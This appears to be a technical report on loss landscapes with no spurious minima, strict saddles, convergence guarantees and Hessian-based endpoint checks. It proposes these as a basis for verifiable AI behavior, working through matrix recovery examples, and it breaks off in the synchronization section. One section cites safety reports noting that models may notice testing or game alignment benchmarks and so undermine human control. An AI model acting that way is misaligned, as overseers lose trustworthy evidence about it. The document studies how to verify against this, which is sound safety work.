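# Training objectives with provably benign landscapes as a route to verifiable AI behavior

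## What a benign landscape is, and the safety argument built on it

Training a machine-learning system means adjusting a large set of numbers, its parameters, to make a single score, the loss, small. The loss measures how badly the system does at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. It depends on all the parameters at once and can be pictured as a landscape, where each point is a possible setting of the parameters and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill using only the slope at the current point, so in general it can end in a valley whose floor is higher than the lowest one. For some losses, mathematicians have proved that every valley floor is as low as the lowest one and that the passes between valleys always offer a way down. They call such a landscape benign.

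A theorem of this kind might matter for AI safety because it describes where training can end. If people know every possible endpoint before training starts, they may be able to prove something about how the finished system behaves. Such a proof would require several further steps, which contain most of the difficulty.

### One loss, worked through

Take a model with two parameters, x and y, that receives a number z and returns xyz. It is a neural network cut down to one connection per layer, without the nonlinear functions that real networks apply between layers. The task is to return z unchanged. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, half the average squared error is

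f(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)².

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. For f, the slopes are (xy − 1)y and (xy − 1)x. Gradient descent, the basic training method, takes repeated small steps against the gradient, so it does not move from a point where the gradient is zero, called a critical point. The critical points of f are the origin and every point on the curve xy = 1.

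The gradient is zero at both minima and saddle points, so telling them apart requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. At the origin, the Hessian of f has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are +1 and −1. Moving away from the origin along the line x = −y raises the loss, while moving along x = y lowers it. The origin is therefore a strict saddle, a critical point with at least one direction of downward curvature.

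The loss is zero on the curve xy = 1. A squared error cannot be negative, so every point on the curve is a global minimum, meaning that no other setting has a lower loss. A local minimum is a setting that no small change improves, and it is called spurious if it is not global. The loss f has no spurious minima, because its only critical point off the curve is the saddle. All its minima also compute the same function. Settings as different as (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both return z for every input z.

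None of this follows from convexity, the usual reason for trusting an optimizer, because f is not convex. If a loss is convex, its value midway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points, and every local minimum is global. But f is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and ½ at the origin, halfway between them.

Chi, Lu and Chen (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, carry out the same calculation for a family of losses. They approximate a symmetric matrix M, with eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, by the outer product of a single vector with itself. The critical points are the origin and suitably scaled eigenvectors of M. At the k-th eigenvector, the curvature in the direction of the leading one is λₖ − λ₁, which is negative for every k above 1, so only the scaled leading eigenvector and its negative are minima. These minima are global,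 but that only means they are the best this model can do, which may still be poor. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and the loss at the global minimum is 1/16 because no single vector reproduces that matrix exactly.

### Why the saddles must be strict

Chi and colleagues define a benign landscape as one in which every local minimum is global and every other critical point where descent might stall is a strict saddle. In *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?*, Ma (2021) warns against dropping the strict-saddle condition, because no algorithm can efficiently optimize some functions whose local minima are all global.

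A second-order stationary point is one where the gradient is zero and no direction curves downward. It need not be a local minimum, because the function can still fall along a direction with zero curvature. Ma's example is the origin of x₁² + x₂³, where the function falls as soon as x₂ turns negative. Adding a third factor to the running example creates the same problem. In the resulting loss, ½(wxy − 1)², every second derivative is zero at the origin, but the loss falls if w, x and y all grow together. The loss is therefore not benign, even though all its local minima are global.

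In practice, training stops near a critical point rather than exactly on it, so a usable theorem must also cover nearby points. Ma's version requires that any point with a nearly zero gradient and almost no downward curvature lie close to a global minimum. The two-factor loss meets this condition. The length of its gradient is |xy − 1| times √(x² + y²), which can be small only near the curve xy = 1, where the global minima lie, or near the origin, where the loss has a downward curvature close to −1. Under Ma's condition, many standard training methods find a near-global minimum in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of parameters and the accuracy required. Without special structure there is no such guarantee, because finding the lowest point of a general polynomial of degree four, the degree of f, is NP-hard. A fast general method for it would also solve a very large class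 of problems thought to have no fast solution.

### Benign and characterized landscapes

A safety argument could still work if some minima are bad, provided that somebody can list and recognize them.

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, plot a convenient case. Three weights multiply together to approximate the number 3, and the loss carries a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, which most neural network training also uses:

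(3 − w₁w₂w₃)² + (4/3)(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²).

We can find every local minimum by setting the derivatives to zero. Four are global minima, mirror images of each other with a product of about 1.93 and a loss of about 7.35. The only other local minimum is the origin, with a loss of 9. The penalty curves upward there while the product term is flat, so training that starts too close to the origin ends at it. The landscape is therefore not benign, but the bad minimum is easy to recognize because all its weights are zero.

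This report calls a landscape characterized when a theorem describes all its local minima, whether or not they are good. According to Kamber and Parhi, Chen and colleagues (2025) characterized the landscape of matrix factorization with weight decay at any depth, giving formulas for all the critical points and exact conditions that sort them into global minima, other local minima, strict saddles and non-strict saddles. Kamber and Parhi also adopt the term "partially benign" for a landscape in which either all local minima are global or all saddles are strict. The term covers landscapes as different as those of the three-factor loss without weight decay, which has only global minima but a flat saddle, and the version with weight decay, which has strict saddles but a spurious minimum.

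### Real data

So far the loss has been the population loss, the average over all the inputs the task could produce. Nobody can compute that in practice, so training uses the empirical loss, the average over the samples at hand. A theorem about the population loss does not automatically hold for the empirical loss.

In the running example, the landscape keeps its shape when the training labels are noisy copies of z. Apart from a constant factor and a constant term, the empirical loss is ½(xy − a)², where a is the slope of the best-fitting line through the samples. The valley moves from xy = 1 to xy = a, and a is close to 1 if the sample is large.

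Ma proves a less trivial case, the generalized linear model, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed increasing function. Its population loss is usually not convex, but it has exactly one local minimum, at the true weights. With n samples and d weights, with high probability every critical point of the empirical loss in a bounded region is within a distance of order √(d log n / n) of the true weights. The proof assumes that the labels come from a model of this form, plus noise. Ma calls this assumption key and notes that some assumption about the data is unavoidable because the worst case is intractable. The corresponding assumption for text collected from the internet would be hard even to state.

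### The argument in five claims

Put together, the route from a landscape theorem to a guarantee about behavior looks like this:

1. Every local minimum of the loss is global.
2. Training reaches one of these minima in a feasible time.
3. Both of those claims hold for the loss on real data.
4. All the global minima behave alike wherever behavior matters.
5. That shared behavior meets the specification, a precise statement of what the system must do.

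Claims 1 to 3 concern optimization, and claims 4 and 5 concern behavior. For a characterized landscape, claim 1 becomes "every local minimum is on a known list", and someone must then check which minimum training has found. For the three weights above, this means multiplying them and restarting training if the product is near zero.

All five claims hold for f, and the last step is easy to show. Suppose the specification requires the output to be within 1 percent of the input. Every global minimum meets it because it returns the input exactly. A near-minimum with a population loss below 0.00005 also meets it, because xy must then be within 0.01 of 1. This keeps the output within 1 percent of the input for every input, including inputs a million times larger than any in training, so the value of the population loss is enough to verify that the specification is met.

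This works because the model can only multiply by a constant, so a single number determines its behavior on every input. Large networks are not restricted in this way. *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many functions can fit the same training data and differ elsewhere. Claim 4 can therefore fail even when claims 1 to 3 are all proven. Claim 5 can fail even if the minimum is unique, because a model that predicts human text perfectly also reproduces the errors and lies in it. Progress on optimization solves neither problem. The restrictions on a model that make claim 4 easy are also likely to limit what it can do.

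### Why anyone wants this, and who has proposed it

Current safety claims about large models rest mostly on experience and testing. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive and so far undetected misalignment in its Claude models is very unlikely. It bases this claim on its record with earlier models, its experience of deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. On two of these four grounds, it concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The limitations it lists include that dangerous propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

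METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. That reason weakens as models become more capable, and they judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly light and based solely on Anthropic's own document. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains more broadly that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

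A theorem about where training ends would not depend on how a model acts while people are watching it. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team has built a research agenda partly on this advantage. In 2025 it proposed seeking "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process with enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity, yields a system that meets a specification. It reasoned that tests of current models may be too weak on their own, while full formal verification may be too hard. An asymptotic guarantee is about the optimum, so the argument also requires evidence that training reaches it, but the team wrote that learning theory guarantees convergence to a near-optimum "only if everything is convex".

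Read literally, that claim is too strong. The loss ½(xy − 1)² is a counterexample, and so are the matrix problems and generalized linear models above. The claim is much closer to the truth for the networks that companies deploy, and the team responded by asking for theory nearer to real networks. It gave the example of singular learning theory, which studies models where many parameter settings compute the same function, as they do along the curve xy = 1. UK AISI also lists as an open problem whether learning theory can detect that a model has reached a local minimum.

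This agenda comes close to the full route because it combines a theorem about the optimum with evidence of convergence and an argument about behavior in use. But its main guarantees concern the equilibrium of a game between AI debaters, and it leaves open what kind of theory would establish convergence. The landscape theorems come from researchers with other aims. Ma and Chi and colleagues set out to explain why simple training methods succeed on problems that look intractable. No single research programme makes all five claims, and UK AISI describes itself as "currently far from" being able to build safety cases on asymptotic guarantees.

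## How gradient methods reach a minimum, and how to check that they have

Claim 2 of the argument is that training reaches a minimum in a feasible time. We can support it either by proving in advance that a training method will do so, or by running an endpoint check, which tests whether the finished model is at or near a global minimum, regardless of how it was trained. Convergence theorems explain much of why descent works, but their assumptions fit large-scale training poorly. Endpoint checks do not need those assumptions, so they are the more promising tool for verification.

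### The strict-saddle condition in numbers

A theorem about speed needs explicit thresholds for what counts as nearly critical. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, required every point to meet at least one of three conditions:

- the gradient has a length of at least ε;
- the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is −γ or lower;
- a local minimum lies within a distance δ, and around it the loss curves upward by at least α in every direction.

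The running example, f = ½(xy − 1)², fails this test because the loss is flat along the curve xy = 1. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) drops the upward curvature requirement and requires only that a local minimum be close. The example meets this weaker condition because, at every point of the plane, either the gradient norm is at least 0.1, or the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is −0.9 or lower, or the curve of minima is less than 0.06 away.

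### How descent gets past a saddle

Suppose training on f starts at (1, −1), on the line x = −y. Everywhere on this line, the gradient points along the line, so gradient descent never leaves it. With a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.8, −0.8) and the second to about (0.67, −0.67), and the steps converge to the saddle point at the origin.

Any noise that pushes training off the line x + y = 0 lets it escape the origin. Near the origin, each step multiplies x − y by 0.9 and x + y by 1.1. A nudge of one millionth off the line therefore grows to about 1 in some 145 steps, and training then moves toward the curve. A nudge a million times smaller takes only about twice as long.

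*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proves that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle. The start can be drawn from any distribution with a density, and the step size must be below 1/L, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. Near the saddle, the only starts that stay there lie on a surface of lower dimension than the space around it, so they have zero volume. Steps this small are reversible, so the starts that reach this surface after any number of steps also have zero volume.

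The theorem requires a single L for the whole space, but f has none because its curvature grows without limit away from the origin. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) covers functions like f, as well as saddles that are not isolated points. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result to several related methods, including coordinate descent and mirror descent. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) covers gradient descent with step sizes chosen by a line search. Even when a method avoids saddles in the limit, it could take impractically long to do so.

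Ge and colleagues bounded the time a gradient method takes to get near a local minimum when it adds a random vector to every gradient. Their theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and that its gradient and Hessian change at limited rates. With step size η, the method gets within a distance of order √η of a local minimum in about 1/η² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the distance therefore takes about 16 times as many steps. The bound also grows polynomially with the number of parameters d, at a rate Jin and colleagues put at d⁴ or worse.

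Jin and colleagues removed nearly all of this dependence. Their method, perturbed gradient descent, takes ordinary steps and adds a small random nudge only when the gradient is small and the last nudge was some time ago. With high probability it finds an approximate second-order stationary point, where the gradient is at most ε and no eigenvalue is below −√(ρε). The number of steps is of order

ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε² · log⁴(d · …).

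Here ℓ and ρ limit how fast the gradient and the Hessian change, f(x₀) − f* is how far the starting value is above the minimum, and the dots stand for quantities other than d. Apart from the logarithm, this is the classical number of steps for reaching a small gradient. Going from a thousand parameters to a million multiplies d⁴ by a trillion, but the logarithmic factor by at most about 16. The proof shows that the points from which descent stays stuck near a saddle form a very thin, curved slab, which a random nudge will almost certainly miss. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a number of steps of order 1/ε⁴ when each gradient is computed from a random sample of the data, as it is in practice.

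### Where these guarantees stop

Without added noise, gradient descent can be much slower. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function of d variables on which descent passes d strict saddles in a row. While plain gradient descent is near one saddle, it drifts closer to the line that leads into the next, so each escape takes longer than the last by a constant factor. From a uniformly random start in a cube, it remains far from every minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. Perturbed gradient descent, which adds noise, spends about the same time at each saddle and reaches a minimum in polynomial time. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) shows that exponential delay can occur with only two variables.

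Real training is noisy because each step uses a random batch of data. But the theorem of Ge and colleagues requires noise in every direction, and Lee and colleagues point out that batch noise is often missing in some directions.

Step sizes are a bigger mismatch between theory and practice. When people train a network on all its data at once with a fixed step size η, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to climb to about 2/η and stay there, which is called the edge of stability. This eigenvalue is twice as large as Lee and colleagues' theorem allows for that step size. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the definition to the noisy, adaptive methods that train language models and tested it on models with up to 787 million parameters. They found the regime in most of the training they examined, though it disappeared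 when the step size became small enough, as it can near the end of a run. The loss still falls over long stretches in this regime, but the standard proofs no longer explain why.

Saddles without downward curvature are a problem with the landscape itself, and a random start does not reliably avoid them. On the function x³, gradient descent with a small fixed step converges to the saddle at 0 from a whole interval of positive starting points. *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (Anandkumar and Ge, 2016) gives an algorithm that also uses third derivatives. It can escape the origin of the three-factor loss ½(wxy − 1)², where the third derivatives are the first to reveal a direction of decrease. With a fourth factor, only the fourth derivatives reveal one at the origin, and the algorithm does not use them. The paper also proves that finding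 a point that passes the fourth-order test is NP-hard in general, even for smooth functions whose minima all lie in a known ball.

Finding a way down from such a saddle is hard in general but easy in some cases, such as at the origin of a product of four weights. These saddles do occur in learning problems. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) describes one in a linear network trained to reproduce its input, where the Hessian has no direction of negative curvature and the loss first decreases at fourth order.

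### Checking the endpoint

If the endpoint check is sound, training may use any method, even one whose steps are too large or whose noise has the wrong form for a convergence theorem to apply.

No efficient check can work for every loss. Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, showed that deciding whether a given point is not a local minimum is NP-complete even for quadratic functions with simple constraints, such as a requirement that no variable be negative. The problem is also hard without constraints, because replacing each nonnegative variable with the square of a new variable turns the quadratic into an unconstrained polynomial of degree four. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, showed that an efficient algorithm can decide whether a point is a local minimum for polynomials of degree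 three or less, so degree four is the lowest degree at which the problem is NP-hard.

Checking whether a point is second-order stationary is easy for a polynomial objective of any degree, because it takes only the gradient and the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Checking whether such a point is a minimum can be hard when the objective has zero curvature in some direction, because the answer then depends on higher derivatives. In a benign landscape, every second-order stationary point is a global minimum, so the first check is enough to verify a global minimum using only local information.

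If the gradient of f is below 0.008 and the smallest eigenvalue is above −0.9, the loss must be below 0.00005, the level at which the model meets its 1 percent specification. The saddle passes the gradient test but fails the eigenvalue test.

Jin and colleagues give the constants for a larger case, approximating a known matrix M of rank r by UUᵀ, where U has r columns. Suppose the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of M is 1. If the gradient of ½‖UUᵀ − M‖² is below 1/24 in length and the smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian is above −1/3, then U lies within 1/3 of a global minimum. Their bounds near the minima then imply that this distance is at most three times the length of the gradient.

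These checks depend on the landscape theorem, because without it the same measurements would be consistent with a spurious minimum or a flat saddle. Ma warns that the strict-saddle condition may be difficult to verify, mathematically or empirically. Even with a theorem, the threshold can be too small to measure. *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) contains a lemma showing that, within a bounded region, any point whose loss is above a target level has either a large gradient or a downward curvature of guaranteed size. But that size contains the factor 1/(512V), where V is the number of states. For 50,000 states, about the size of a language model's vocabulary, this factor alone is about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

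Hessians also require smooth losses, but networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through, have kinks. If M data points sit exactly on kinks, up to 2ᴹ smooth pieces can meet at one parameter setting. *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) gives a test for two-layer networks that avoids checking the pieces one by one. The test either finds a direction that lowers the loss or reports that the point is a local minimum or a second-order stationary point. Its worst-case time is still exponential in the number of certain constraints, but the paper's experiments found few or none of them.

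### What the measurement costs

The Hessian of a model with 100 billion parameters has 10²² entries, far too many to store. But estimating its smallest eigenvalue requires only its products with chosen vectors. To approximate the product with a unit vector v, one computes the gradient a small step forward and a small step back along v, then divides the difference between the gradients by the distance between the two points. The Lanczos algorithm starts from a random vector and uses repeated products to build a small matrix whose extreme eigenvalues approximate those of the full Hessian.

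*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) used this approach to estimate hundreds of leading eigenvalues of a 70-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight processors. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) extended it to 100 billion parameters. Each Hessian-vector product in the later paper takes about as much computation as two gradients, and the rest of the algorithm added less than 2 percent in the paper's tests. For a 32-billion-parameter model on eight processors, a product over a batch of 64 passages took 9.4 seconds, so a hundred iterations would take about 16 minutes.

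That measures the curvature of the loss on 64 passages. A hundred iterations over all the training data would need 200 gradient passes, about 200 times the gradient computation of a training run that reads its data once. In practice the check must use a sample, which adds sampling error. Numerical error also limits how small a curvature the check can detect. Granziol and Juarev put the typical error of a product at around 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format bfloat16, so a curvature of 10⁻⁸ would be undetectable.

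A vector along which the loss curves downward proves that the point is not a minimum, but the algorithm can miss such a vector because, in exact arithmetic, its estimate of the smallest eigenvalue can be too high but never too low. A random starting vector and enough iterations make a miss unlikely, so a pass is strong statistical evidence, though not proof, that no such vector exists.

The stopping rule in perturbed gradient descent is a similar check on the endpoint, but it takes less computation because it needs only gradients. The algorithm nudges the model's parameters at random, runs descent for a fixed number of steps, and stops if the loss has not fallen by a set amount. When it stops, the point before the nudge is, with high probability, approximately second-order stationary. However, the thresholds depend on ℓ and ρ, which nobody knows for a large network.

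### Certificates that need no curvature

If the lowest possible loss is known, comparing it with the model's loss shows how close training came to a global minimum. Squared error can't be below zero, so a model with a squared error of 0.00001 has a loss within 0.00001 of the global minimum. This check requires neither a Hessian nor a theorem about the landscape. It works best when the target is realizable, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces it exactly. With noisy labels or ordinary text, the lowest loss is above zero and usually unknown.

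Some training problems have a companion maximization problem, called the dual, in which every admissible solution gives a lower bound on the loss. A model's loss can exceed the minimum by at most the difference between that loss and the best bound found. Such bounds are available for some shallow networks that can be trained as convex programs.

### Can theory detect that a model is at a local minimum?

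UK AISI asks whether we can check that training has sufficiently converged, because safety proofs about the equilibrium of a training game hold only if it has. For an arbitrary loss, hardness results rule out an efficient exact test for a local minimum unless P = NP. If the loss has a strict-saddle theorem with usable constants, we can test for a local minimum to within measurement tolerance. If the landscape is also benign, the same test shows that the minimum is global.

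Language models fall between these cases. No landscape theorem covers whole language models, but the second-order test can still show that a model is not at a minimum, and so far it has. Cai and colleagues found downward curvature throughout language-model pretraining, usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest upward curvature. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that pretrained models have not reached a strict local minimum, since their gradients shrink without vanishing and further training improves them. *WinQ* (2026) reports negative eigenvalues near the end of training for language models whose weights are rounded to low precision. A guarantee for such models would therefore have to cover every point with low enough loss, including points that are not minima.

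Checking that training has reached an equilibrium requires more than checking for a minimum. In a game between two AI debaters, each has its own loss, which depends on what the other does. Running the second-order test on each debater while holding the other fixed could reveal a small change that helps one of them, but it could not rule out a large change of strategy that helps more unless each debater's loss also had a benign landscape.

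## Matrix recovery and phase retrieval: the best-understood cases

The most complete landscape theorems are about reconstructing a hidden matrix, signal or set of points from indirect measurements. If the measurements determine the hidden object, all the global minima represent it, so a proof that training reaches a global minimum also establishes what the model will output. The remaining questions are whether the loss has bad local minima and whether the answer changes when the data are a finite sample.

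| Problem | What we observe | What we want |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix sensing | Weighted sums of a matrix's entries | The matrix |
| Matrix completion | A random subset of a matrix's entries | The other entries |
| Phase retrieval | Squares of weighted sums of a signal's entries | The signal, up to its sign |
| Synchronization | Noisy comparisons between pairs of rotations or reflections | Each rotation or reflection, relative to the others |
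| Distance geometry | Distances between pairs of points | The arrangement of the points |

All five can be written as a search for a matrix of the form UUᵀ, where U has few columns. Such a matrix has low rank, meaning all its columns are combinations of a few vectors. In phase retrieval, for example, U is the single column x, and the square of a weighted sum of x's entries is a weighted sum of the entries of xxᵀ. Low-rank adapters, a common tool for fine-tuning language models, use a similar factored form.

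### Why a wrong point cannot be a local minimum

Suppose first that we observe every entry of the hidden matrix M*, which has rank r and equals U*U*ᵀ for some U* with r columns. The loss is

f(U) = ½‖UUᵀ − M*‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The correct factor is not unique, because rotating U* leaves the product unchanged. Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, take the correct factor nearest to U and write Δ for the difference between U and that factor. They then prove that the loss curves downward along Δ at every critical point that is wrong.

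The argument needs only a little algebra. Let E = UUᵀ − M* be the error, and let P = UΔᵀ + ΔUᵀ and D = ΔΔᵀ. Since U − Δ is a correct factor, M* = (U − Δ)(U − Δ)ᵀ, and multiplying this out gives E = P − D. Along the line through U in the direction Δ, the loss is

f(U + tΔ) = ½‖E + tP + t²D‖².

Its slope at t = 0 is ⟨E, P⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries, which is zero at a critical point. Its second derivative there is ‖P‖² + 2⟨E, D⟩. Substituting P = E + D and using ⟨E, P⟩ = 0 turns this into

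‖D‖² − 3‖E‖².

The last step is to show that ‖D‖² is at most 2‖E‖², which holds only because Δ leads to the nearest correct factor. If U is a single number u, the correct factors are u* and −u*, and the nearer one has the same sign as u. If u* is the nearer one, then D = (u − u*)² is at most |u − u*| · |u + u*| = |u² − u*²|, which is the size of E. If Δ led to −u* instead, D would be 4u*² at u = u*, even though the error there is zero. For matrices, Ge, Jin and Zheng prove the bound with a factor of 2, which is enough to make the second derivative along Δ at most −‖E‖². A critical point with any error is therefore not a local minimum.

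A second inequality in the paper limits the length of Δ. It implies that the Hessian at every wrong critical point has an eigenvalue of about −0.83σ or lower, where σ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of M*. All the saddles are therefore strict, so methods that escape strict saddles find M*.

### What partial observation requires

In matrix sensing we observe only m weighted sums ⟨A₁, M*⟩, …, ⟨Aₘ, M*⟩, and the loss is half the average squared error on them. The proof still works if the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. The restricted isometry property makes this precise. It requires that, for every matrix X of rank at most 2r,

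(1 − δ)‖X‖² ≤ (1/m) Σ ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖X‖².

Rank 2r is enough because E is the difference of two matrices of rank at most r. Measurement can enlarge the term ‖D‖² by a factor of 1 + δ and shrink 3‖E‖² by a factor of 1 − δ. The bound on the curvature therefore becomes [2(1 + δ) − 3(1 − δ)]‖E‖² = −(1 − 5δ)‖E‖², which is negative whenever δ is below 1/5.

Ge, Jin and Zheng state their theorem for δ = 1/10, with constants that can be used to check the point where training stops. If the gradient has length at most ε and every Hessian eigenvalue is above −0.2σ, then U is within 20ε/σ of a correct factor. For example, if σ = 1 and the eigenvalue condition holds, a gradient of length 0.0005 means that U is within 0.01 of a correct factor.

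If the entries of each Aᵢ are independent Gaussians, the property holds with high probability once m exceeds a constant times r(d₁ + d₂) for a d₁ × d₂ matrix of rank r. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5, that threshold is a constant times 10,000, while the matrix has a million entries. A matrix that is not symmetric needs two factors, U and V, and a penalty that keeps them similar in size. Without the penalty, U can grow while V shrinks and their product stays the same, just as x and y can in ½(xy − 1)².

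Matrix completion does not satisfy the restricted isometry property. A matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank 1, but a random sample of entries will probably miss that entry and show only zeros. The theorem for completion therefore assumes incoherence, which means that no few rows or columns carry too much of the matrix. For a symmetric d × d matrix, no row of the table formed by its r leading eigenvectors may be longer than √(μr/d), where μ measures how unevenly the matrix spreads over its rows. The loss also gets a penalty on long rows of U. Every local minimum is then correct, with high probability, if the fraction of entries observed is at least a constant times

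μ³r⁴κ⁴ log d / d,

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. For fixed μ, r and κ, this is about d log d entries out of d². But doubling the rank multiplies the requirement by 16, and incoherence is an assumption about the very matrix nobody has seen.

In phase retrieval, the number of measurements needed for a benign landscape depends on the loss. The standard smooth loss averages the squared errors in the squared measurements, so it is a polynomial of degree four. *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval* (2022) proves that, with high probability, this loss has no spurious minima given on the order of n log n Gaussian measurements of a signal with n entries, improving on the previous bound of n log³ n. *Global convergence of gradient descent for phase retrieval* (2024) lists modified losses that need only on the order of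 n measurements because they grow quadratically far from the origin.

### The sharp threshold

The limit of 1/5 on δ comes from the method of proof. The true threshold is 1/2, and a loss with two parameters shows what happens there:

g(x, y) = (x² − 1)² + 2x²y² + y⁴ + δ(4x²y² − 2y²).

This is a sensing problem with isometry constant δ, in which the hidden 2 × 2 matrix has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The global minima are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where g is zero. The gradient also vanishes at (x, y) = (0, √δ), where the curvature is 8δ in the y direction and 4(2δ − 1)(δ + 1) in the x direction. When δ is below 1/2, the curvature in the x direction is negative and the point is a strict saddle. When δ is above 1/2, both curvatures are positive and the point is a spurious local minimum with a loss of 1 − δ².

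Up to a constant factor, the case δ = 1/2 comes from *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?* by Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues (2018). They call the bad point a spurious local minimum, but it is a flat saddle, because raising x by a small t and lowering y² by 2t² reduces g by 3t⁴. Even so, 12 percent of their 100,000 runs of stochastic gradient descent from random starts failed, and their plots show runs stuck around this point.

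Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*, proved that any δ below 1/2 rules out spurious minima when the hidden matrix has rank one. For each pair of a hidden matrix and a wrong point, they asked how small δ can be if some set of measurements makes the wrong point second-order stationary. Finding this smallest δ is a convex problem, and minimizing a lower bound on it over all pairs gives 1/2. Zhang (2021), in *Sharp Global Guarantees for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery in the Overparameterized Regime*, extended the result to every rank.

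This sharp theorem is hard to use because its assumption is hard to check. Verifying the restricted isometry property for a given set of measurements is NP-hard in general. Zhang and colleagues also note that linear maps from real applications usually have restricted isometry constants between 0.99 and 0.9999, far above the threshold. The theorem therefore suits experiments where people choose random measurements, but it does not cover most other data. Training often succeeds on such data anyway, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

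With a good starting point, a weaker assumption can be enough. If the hidden matrix has rank one and δ is at least 0.787, the 2019 paper guarantees that any descent method that reaches a second-order stationary point will recover the matrix, provided that its initial loss is below (1 − δ)² times the loss at zero. For δ = 0.99, the initial loss must be below one ten-thousandth of the loss at zero.

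### Removing bad minima by adding dimensions

Another way to relax the assumption is to give U more columns than the hidden matrix needs. Zhang shows that when U has r columns, the threshold for a rank-one hidden matrix rises from 1/2 to 1/(1 + 1/√r), or 2/3 for four columns. The isometry must then also hold for matrices of higher rank. On a 4 × 4 version of the counterexample, stochastic gradient descent failed in 11 of 100 runs with one column and in none with two.

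The extra columns make it harder to check where training ended. Their correct value is zero, and near zero the loss can be as flat as u⁴, whose gradient is only 0.004 at u = 0.1. A tiny gradient is therefore no longer evidence that the parameters are close to correct. Zhang does not expect the strict-saddle condition to hold in this setting.

In distance geometry, the restricted isometry property fails badly, but searching in extra dimensions still works. The goal is to place n points so that their distances match a given list. The usual loss, the squared-stress, is half the sum of (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² − dᵢⱼ²)² over all pairs with a known distance dᵢⱼ. If the true points lie in ℓ dimensions and the search also uses ℓ dimensions, the loss can have spurious minima even when every pairwise distance is known exactly. *Sensor network localization has a benign landscape after low-dimensional relaxation*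 (2025) gives the intuition that extra dimensions may open downhill paths around a bad minimum. For instance, a point on the wrong side of its neighbor on a line must pass through it to reach the correct side, but in a plane it can go around.

In August, *Doubling the dimension yields a benign landscape for the squared-stress* (Criscitiello, 2026) proved that if all the distances between points in ℓ dimensions are known, searching in 2(ℓ + 1) dimensions makes the landscape benign for every arrangement of the points. In October, *One Extra Dimension Suffices for the Complete-Graph Squared-Stress* (2026) reduced this to ℓ + 1. For points in three-dimensional space, searching in four dimensions is now known to be enough, down from eight, and the global minima still reproduce the true arrangement.

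This result depends heavily on complete data. Criscitiello notes that ℓ + 1 dimensions can fail if even one distance is missing. When all distances are known, a standard eigenvalue calculation finds the points without descent, so the theorem is more useful for understanding landscapes than for locating points.

### Noise in synchronization

In synchronization, each hidden object is a d × d orthogonal matrix Oᵢ, which represents a rotation or reflection. For every pair, we observe OᵢOⱼᵀ plus noise. The search replaces each Oᵢ with a d × k matrix, with k ≥ d and perpendicular rows of length one. Minimizing the squared error over the original orthogonal matrices is NP-hard in general, even for d = 1, when each matrix is +1 or −1, so a useful theorem has to assume that the noise is limited.

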